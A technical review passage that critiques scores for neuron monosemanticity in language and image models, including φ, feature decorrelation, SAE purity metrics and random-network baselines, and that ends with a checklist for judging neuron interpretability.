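By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. Among the GPT-2 models, the two largest, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, are more monosemantic than the one with 355 million. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, is less monosemantic than all three, although it is from a different family and had different training data. Yan and colleagues conclude that there is no clear relationship between size and monosemanticity, and that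 comparing different models may be unreliable.

The proxy has its own problem when used to compare models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a normalisation step multiplies each input to the layer by a learned scale before the neurons apply their weights. Doubling all the scales (and the constants that the same step adds) while halving the weights would leave every activation unchanged but halve the product. Researchers can avoid this by merging the scales into the weights first. Otherwise, a difference between two models may reflect only how training happened to divide the scaling between the learned scales and the weights.

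### A measure based on different inputs

The proxy can't be used on Llama models, which have no bias, so Yan and colleagues introduced a second measure called feature decorrelation. They run different texts through the model and compute 1 minus the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of activations. The score is 0 if two texts produce activations in the same proportions and 1 if the two lists are at right angles.

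Yan and colleagues used decorrelation to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely. In Llama-2-7B, decorrelation rose after DPO. The weight-based proxy also rose in the earlier layers of three GPT-2 models. They took this as evidence that better models are more monosemantic and added a term to DPO that rewards decorrelation.

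However, cosine similarity can't measure the behaviour of single neurons. Let u and v be the activations for two texts, and let R be a rotation, which mixes the neurons while preserving lengths and angles. For any rotation, RᵀR is the identity matrix, so

(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v.

The lengths of u and v don't change either, so their cosine similarity stays the same.

For example, suppose one neuron outputs 1 on French text and 0 on code, and a second does the reverse. The activations are (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for code, and their similarity is 0. Rotating them by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The similarity is still 0, but now both neurons respond to both features.

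Rotating a layer's outputs can change φ greatly. For example, a layer can have 100 neurons that each output 1 on a different 1 percent of inputs and 0 otherwise, so that each neuron scores 99 on its own feature. A rotation can spread every feature over the whole layer, so that each input produces 0.1 in about half of the neurons and −0.1 in the rest. Every neuron then has a mean close to 0 and a variance of about 0.01, so φ is about 1 on every input. The rotation lowers the highest φ from 99 to about 1 but leaves the decorrelation of every pair of inputs unchanged.

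Yan and colleagues' mathematical justification has the same weakness. They take a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions and point out that WᵀW is diagonal if there is no superposition. But (RW)ᵀRW equals WᵀW for any rotation R, so a diagonal WᵀW shows that the features are at right angles to one another, not that each has its own neuron. Decorrelation can also be low in a layer with only monosemantic neurons, because similar inputs, such as two French recipes, should activate many of the same neurons.

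As evidence, the paper reports that the new term increased the variance across a layer's coordinates, which the paper treats as a sign of sparsity. This variance does depend on individual neurons, but doubling every activation would quadruple it without making the layer any sparser.

The term itself seems useful. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, one each about toxic language, negative thoughts and sycophancy, and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. Their method beat ordinary DPO in all nine comparisons. On toxic language, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44 to 56 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 30 to 43 percent for its chat version, but only from 56 to 57 percent for Llama-3-8B.

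They also tested a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which does depend on individual neurons. The 45° rotation raises the sum for the activations (1, 0) from 1 to 1.41, so this penalty favours the version with one neuron per feature. The penalty beat ordinary DPO in only five of nine comparisons and lost to decorrelation in eight. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping different inputs apart rather than from making individual neurons more selective.

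### Monosemantic features and noisy data

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a different case for monosemanticity, based on robustness. They pretrained an image network without labels and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. They compared the ordinary outputs with two alternatives they expected to be more monosemantic: the latents of an SAE, and the outputs of a network trained to produce no negative values.

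To check that the alternatives were more monosemantic, they measured class purity, which they called "semantic consistency". On photographs from 100 classes, the ordinary outputs scored 1.0 percent, the SAE latents 7.2 and the non-negative outputs 12.3. A score of 1.0 percent is the lowest possible, and any unit that is never exactly zero gets it if the classes are equally common and every nonzero value counts as active, so it doesn't show how selective the ordinary outputs were.

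The robustness results are clearer. The researchers replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested the classifier on correct labels.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary outputs | SAE latents | Non-negative outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |

Even when 90 percent of the labels are wrong, the classifier can learn something, because each wrong class gets less than 1 percent of the labels and the right one gets 10 percent. The alternatives also did better when the researchers added noise to the test images. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the non-negative version was 3.7 percentage points better with a tenth of the training images, but only 0.5 points better with all of them.

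The gains are much larger than those of MEmeL or L2E, but they may not be due to monosemanticity. Both alternatives produce many zeros, and a classifier with fewer active inputs per image may be less able to memorise wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the most active unit's purity averaged 22.5 percent on correctly classified images and 16.3 percent on misclassified ones. This fits their explanation, but distinctive images could both activate purer units and be easier to classify.

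Their language-model experiment depends even more on sparsity. They fine-tuned a Llama model with MonoLoRA, a method that makes the changes to the model's activations sparse, and used the share of zeros to measure monosemanticity. On a sentiment task, the model's answers had an average harmfulness score of 3.5 with MonoLoRA and 7.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of general instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 6.0 and 6.1.

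### How much of the conflict is real

Both methods could help the same model, although their recommendations seem opposed. Wang and colleagues want to spread each feature over more neurons, which lowers φ. Yan and colleagues want different inputs to produce different activations. The 100-neuron layer shows that a network can spread its features over more neurons without affecting how much its activations differ between inputs.

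Differences in test conditions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained small artificial networks to compress 40 features into 20 dimensions. With clean data, a classifier using the polysemantic version was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the monosemantic version, which could represent only 20 of the features. With 90 percent wrong labels, the monosemantic version did better, at 31 percent compared with 26 percent. Wang and colleagues used clean benchmarks, so their results and the robustness results could both be right.

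Results from newer methods for producing monosemantic neurons don't show whether monosemanticity helps or hurts performance. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained separate groups of neurons on separate categories of image. They used language models to describe each of 430 neurons and to rate whether the description fitted the neuron's top images. About 83 percent of the images were rated as fitting, but the researchers had already selected these neurons for having similar top images. Whole networks trained with the method reached 75.8 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set, slightly above the 74.9 percent of the best related method and well below the 87.9 percent of standard training. The related methods all train each layer separately, so the gap to standard training is probably not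 caused by monosemanticity.

A network can become more monosemantic while its predictions stay the same. *DUNE* (2026) splits polysemantic neurons into subunits that respond to more specific concepts, and the new network matches the original's accuracy up to rounding. Earlier methods lost up to seven percentage points of accuracy.

Conversely, training can change a model in ways that a score for single neurons would not detect. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) adds a training penalty that arranges related neurons into clusters. The clusters had more influence on the model's predictions than random groups of neurons, but single neurons were no more selective than before.

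The disagreement about model size is harder to explain because both sides studied Pythia models, but they measured different things. One side measured how many neurons respond to nine labelled features, while the other measured a product of weights that can change without affecting any activation. Neither result establishes whether the typical neuron in a larger model responds to more features.

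## Why a high score does not show that a neuron is interpretable

A neuron is interpretable if a person can say in a few words when it is active and what the model does with its output, and the description still holds on new inputs. A high φ shows only that the neuron's activation is occasionally far from its average. The neuron must meet several other conditions to be interpretable, and it can fail any of them and still have a high score.

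### From rare to single-featured

A neuron that responds to two features gets the same φ as a neuron that responds to one if the two neurons are on equally often. The mixture is even harder to detect when one feature is much rarer than the other. In the GPT2-small neuron that Foote describes, strong activations for the main behaviour outnumbered those for the rare one by almost 50 to 1. If such a neuron is on for 1 percent of inputs, it scores 99, compared with 101 if it lacked the rare behaviour. A person reading the examples would probably miss the rare behaviour too, as Foote points out, so the problem is not limited to φ.

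The rare behaviour may not matter much for a summary of what that neuron usually does, because a description of the main behaviour would be right for about 98 percent of its strong activations. It does matter to someone who wants to remove a feature, because switching the neuron off also removes the rare behaviour.

### From one dataset to text in general

A neuron can respond to different features in different collections of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the 768 coordinates of its final layer at a marker at the start of each sentence. They then picked some coordinates at random and, for each one, looked at the ten sentences from each collection with the highest activation.

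The top sentences for neuron 221 in a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of the collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

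The researchers also tested how easily people find patterns. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, from a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or from a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
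| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences are therefore real, in that random sentences seldom have them. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. The four collections also occupy separate regions of the space, so a different group of neighbours lies farthest out in each.

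Pooling the collections would not have solved the problem. In 62 percent of the comparisons between two collections, the top ten sentences from one collection all had higher activations than the top ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would have shown only one of the two patterns.

Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs passed this test, compared with the 1.7 percent expected by chance. About 1.6 percent passed in all four collections with the same trend, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the share that passed in any one collection. The tokens that passed most often were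 quotation marks and words such as "can" and "is", which are not the concepts most people hope to find.

Later studies partly answer the objection by looking beyond the strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a language model to describe what each unit responds to, then scored each description by how well it predicted the unit's activations. The scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen fragments of text than on a mixture of random fragments and those with the highest activations. The mixture therefore gave scores that were too high, but the SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives on random fragments, especially in the early layers.

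Individual latents can look much less interpretable at weaker activations. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show one whose strongest activations included surgeons and operating theatres, while its weaker ones included shoes, X-rays and football. This problem affects φ most when a researcher uses its maximum or a high quantile, because these summaries depend on the same inputs that produced the illusion in BERT.

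### Neurons and other directions

In the table, neurons do no better than random directions. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the coordinates come from BERT's final hidden state, where Elhage and colleagues would not expect single coordinates to be special. Neurons inside the blocks might do better because an activation function acts on each of them separately. However, the neurons of this kind that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases also fired on many unrelated phrases once the test included more text.

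The choice of coordinates matters even more if a researcher searches for directions with a high φ. Suppose a layer has d coordinates that are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. (Rotating and rescaling can bring any layer into this form, provided no coordinate is redundant, without changing which directions are available.) Let v be the difference between one input's activations and their means. The variance along every direction of length 1 is also 1, so the φ of the input along such a direction w is (w · v)². This is largest when w points along v, where it equals

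‖v‖² = v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d².

Each term is the input's φ on one coordinate and averages about 1 over all inputs, so the sum averages about d. In a layer of 2,560 coordinates, the best direction for an input therefore has an average φ of about 2,560, even if the layer contains only noise. Any fixed direction has an average φ of 1.

One argument for scoring neurons, rather than directions found by a search, is that the architecture fixes neurons in advance, so nobody has selected them for having a high φ. Someone who trains an SAE or rotates a layer to find sparse directions has to show that the same search would not have found equally high scores in noise.

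### From coherent to understandable

Even if a neuron responds to a single feature everywhere, a person may be unable to name that feature. For the handwritten-digit network, Foote trained an SAE to make the inputs that activate each latent more alike. The average distance between the inputs that activated one latent was only 0.01, so by his measure the latent was almost perfectly monosemantic. It responds to lines or curves across the middle of the image, particularly towards the left and right edges, and raises the probability of a 9, a 6 or a 4, and to a lesser extent of a 7 or an 8. This feature can be described, but hardly anyone would have thought to label it as a concept.

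*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applied MonoScore to 50 latents using a sample of 5,000 items, says that the score measures how close together a latent's items lie in the embedding space, not whether the latent's label makes sense. The human study by Pach and colleagues doesn't show that high-scoring neurons have sensible labels either. Its participants chose the grid of photographs that looked more alike, which they could do without being able to say what the photographs had in common or predict which other photographs would activate the neuron.

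Automated explanations test something closer to understanding, but the design of the test matters. In the study by Tang and colleagues, two language models judged from captions whether a neuron's explanation applied to each of its 20 top images. They said yes about 83 percent of the time and gave the same answer for 91 percent of the images. (Judges who said yes that often, but independently of each other, would have agreed on 71 percent.)

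All 8,600 judgments concerned images that strongly activated the neuron. An explanation such as "a photograph of an object" would therefore get a nearly perfect score, even though it would apply equally well to images that don't activate the neuron. The study also reports no results for neurons with dissimilar top images. So it shows that language models can usually describe a coherent set of images, but not how much more interpretable a neuron with a high coherence score is than one with a low score.

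Human judgment is also an inconsistent standard. Bolukbasi and colleagues' six annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set of sentences. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* adds that whether a neuron is judged monosemantic depends on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and the level of detail in the description.

### From understandable to used by the model

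φ depends on what goes into a neuron and not on what happens to its output. If we set all of a French neuron's output weights to zero, its φ and its F1 score stay the same, but the neuron no longer affects the model at all. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared two kinds of intervention. Full masking sets the most active neurons for a feature to zero on every input. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces an activation only if its size is typical of the feature. For an activation x, it calculates the probability π that x came from an input with the feature, assuming that all features are equally common:

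π = f(x | target feature) / Σ f(x | feature i),

where f is the distribution of the neuron's activation for each feature. If x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's mean for the target feature, APP replaces it with (1 − π)x. A neuron with the same distribution for all four news topics has π = 0.25 and keeps three quarters of its activation on every topic. If an activation of 4 almost always means sport, π is near 1 and APP removes nearly all of it.

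The table compares Gemma-2-2B with the sparser of the two SAEs that have about 65,000 latents. Selectivity is the accuracy lost on the target feature minus the average accuracy lost on the other features, in percentage points.

| Labelled set and model | Selectivity, APP | Selectivity, full masking | Rise in perplexity, APP | Rise in perplexity, full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, base model | 22.4 | 11.5 | 0.57 | 22.87 |
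| Parts of speech, SAE | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.34 | 1.71 |
| News topics, base model | 34.7 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 16.91 |
| News topics, SAE | 60.1 | 60.2 | 0.23 | 4.76 |

The SAEs gave better results than the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons with APP. With full masking they did so in 19 of 40, as we would expect if their higher separability made no difference. Across models and labelled sets, separability correlated with selectivity at 0.77 for the partial methods and 0.66 for full masking.

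These results support the separability score mostly as a guide to where APP should work best, because APP uses the same distributions that the score summarises. Switching off a high-scoring neuron completely (full masking) may work much less well. In all four SAEs tested on Gemma, full masking had no selective effect on accuracy for parts of speech.

The deletion test by Filus and Pokuciński shows even less about the original model, because they deleted latents from the input of a classifier they had trained themselves. The test shows which latents that classifier relies on, and CLIP or DINOv3 may use the same information differently. The correlation with monosemanticity also depends on how many latents they deleted. For CLIP, it was 0.78 for the Tversky score and 0.72 for MonoScore when they deleted one latent, but 0.16 and 0.00 when they deleted 32.

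The most relevant causal evidence for φ still comes from the French neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues held it at zero, prediction error on French text rose, but they had found the neuron using labels, not its φ.

### Scores in random networks

A score meant to detect what a network has learned should be lower if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for SAE latents in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each: the model before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a version that kept only the trained embeddings. As a control, they also replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random numbers, drawn anew each time a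 token appeared.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a passage. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. The trained and random versions differed more in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

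The explanations of the random models' latents may be correct. Text already has a sparse structure, because most words are rare, and a random network largely preserves it. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to explain whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, in bits of entropy. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, while in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. So the trained models contained more abstract features, but the explanation scores didn't reveal them.

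φ would be even less use for this comparison if we applied it to the latents. In the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on the smallest Pythia model, 32 of 32,768 latents are active at a time. If all latents are on equally often and at a constant strength, each is on for one input in 1,024 and scores 1,023. The design of the SAE fixes this number, so it is the same for a trained network and a random one.

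A single neuron in a random network adds up many unrelated inputs, so the total should be roughly normally distributed and φ should seldom be very high. But the activation function changes the distribution. For example, replacing negative totals with zero raises the kurtosis from 3 to 5.4 and the share of inputs with φ above 9 from 0.27 to 1.6 percent. A researcher who compared a trained neuron with a normal distribution would mistake that increase for an effect of training. The right comparison is with a random network of the same design.

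### How far the scores agree

Scores that measure the same property should rank neurons similarly. MonoScore and the Tversky score do so for some SAEs, but in tests by Filus and Pokuciński, the rank correlation between the two scores was as low as 0.22 for one SAE trained on CLIP. In one DINOv3 example, a latent for islands and musical instruments had a Tversky score of 0.12, and a latent for animals, textures, boats and food had 0.05. Both had a MonoScore of about 0.3, but the second latent's was higher.

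The disagreement is larger for the SAEs in the MonoLoss experiments. The table gives the averages for four SAE designs that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained without MonoLoss on an image classifier.

| SAE design | MonoScore | Class purity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.238 | 0.128 |
| BatchTopK | 0.245 | 0.152 |
| JumpReLU | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Vanilla (the oldest design) | 0.371 | 0.002 |

The two scores rank the first three designs in the same order, but the vanilla SAE has the highest MonoScore and by far the lowest purity. This could happen if its latents are weakly active on nearly every photograph. Purity counts every activation above zero, however small. MonoScore gives weak activations little weight, and for such latents it can't fall far below the average similarity of two photographs.

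*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested an easily computed score that researchers often use in place of a direct measure of monosemanticity while training an SAE. The score combines the share of latents that are never active, the sparsity and the reconstruction error. Across SAE configurations, its rank correlation with a direct measure was 0.71 for the latents' strongest activations but only 0.36 for all activations. The top ten configurations by each measure had only one or two in common. Two random lists of ten would share about two if there were about 48 configurations, as the reported p-values suggest. The score can therefore separate good SAEs from bad ones, but it can't identify the best.

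None of these comparisons includes φ. Its agreement with MonoScore, for example, is unknown.

### When the score becomes a target

Training can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a neuron that detects French text is on for 1 percent of inputs and scores 99. If it stops responding to half of the French texts, it is on for 0.5 percent of inputs and scores 199, although it has become a worse detector.

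Training against φ can lower a neuron's score without making the neuron less monosemantic. If the same detector's response is 1 and training adds background noise with a variance of 0.1, a typical response scores about 1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 9. The neuron still responds only to French, but its φ has fallen by about 90 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore can't use lower φ values alone to show that L2E makes neurons less monosemantic.

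Training on a similarity score also lowered the accuracy of Foote's SAE and made Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' image classifiers overfit. Foote's latents shifted to broader features, with the typical latent active on 32 test images instead of 7. But Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' SAEs improved on class purity, which the training did not target, and a study that trains on its own score needs this kind of evidence.

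### What a cheap score is good for

A score can be useful without proving that a neuron is interpretable. Suppose 80 of a layer's 4,000 neurons are monosemantic, and that 90 percent of these and 5 percent of the others have a φ above some cut-off. Then 72 monosemantic neurons and 196 others pass. Only 27 percent of the neurons that pass are monosemantic, but that is far more than the 2 percent in the whole layer, and a researcher can find 72 of the 80 by examining 268 neurons instead of 4,000. These numbers are invented, but the high kurtosis of the mostly interpretable universal neurons in GPT-2 suggests that this kind of screening can work. It would still miss neurons whose activation changes gradually, such as those for position in the text.

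Scores that take little compute are also useful for following one model over time, because many of their faults, such as the influence of feature frequency or of the encoder's baseline similarity, stay the same if the inputs and the encoder do. Filus and Pokuciński computed both of their scores after every pass through the training data. In SAEs trained on DINOv3, both scores rose at first, then fell and levelled off. Their smaller ups and downs often coincided, which is unlikely to be an accident because the two scores have different weaknesses. The pattern did not hold for BLIP2, where the Tversky score fell from the start.

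*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* makes similarly limited use of kurtosis. It uses the score to test whether one group of neurons becomes more selective than another as models grow, not to decide which neurons are monosemantic. A biased score can still be used for this comparison if the bias affects both groups equally.

### Checks before calling a neuron interpretable

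- Compare the score with a baseline from a random network of the same design, on the same inputs. For scores that use labels or similarity, shuffling a neuron's activations among the inputs is a cheaper baseline. It does nothing for φ computed over a fixed set, because the same activations in a different order have the same mean, variance and scores.
- Repeat the test on a second dataset from a different source, and read inputs from the whole range of activations as well as the strongest ones.
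- Add a score of another kind. A high φ and a high kurtosis are nearly the same evidence, whereas a high φ and a high F1 score on labelled text are not.
- Replace the neuron's activation with its average and measure the change in prediction error on inputs with and without the feature. Do the same for randomly chosen neurons.
- For a score computed during training, state what share of the old mean each update keeps. If the share is 99 percent, a batch's influence falls to 37 percent after another 100 batches, so a feature that returns only every 1,000 batches will look new each time.
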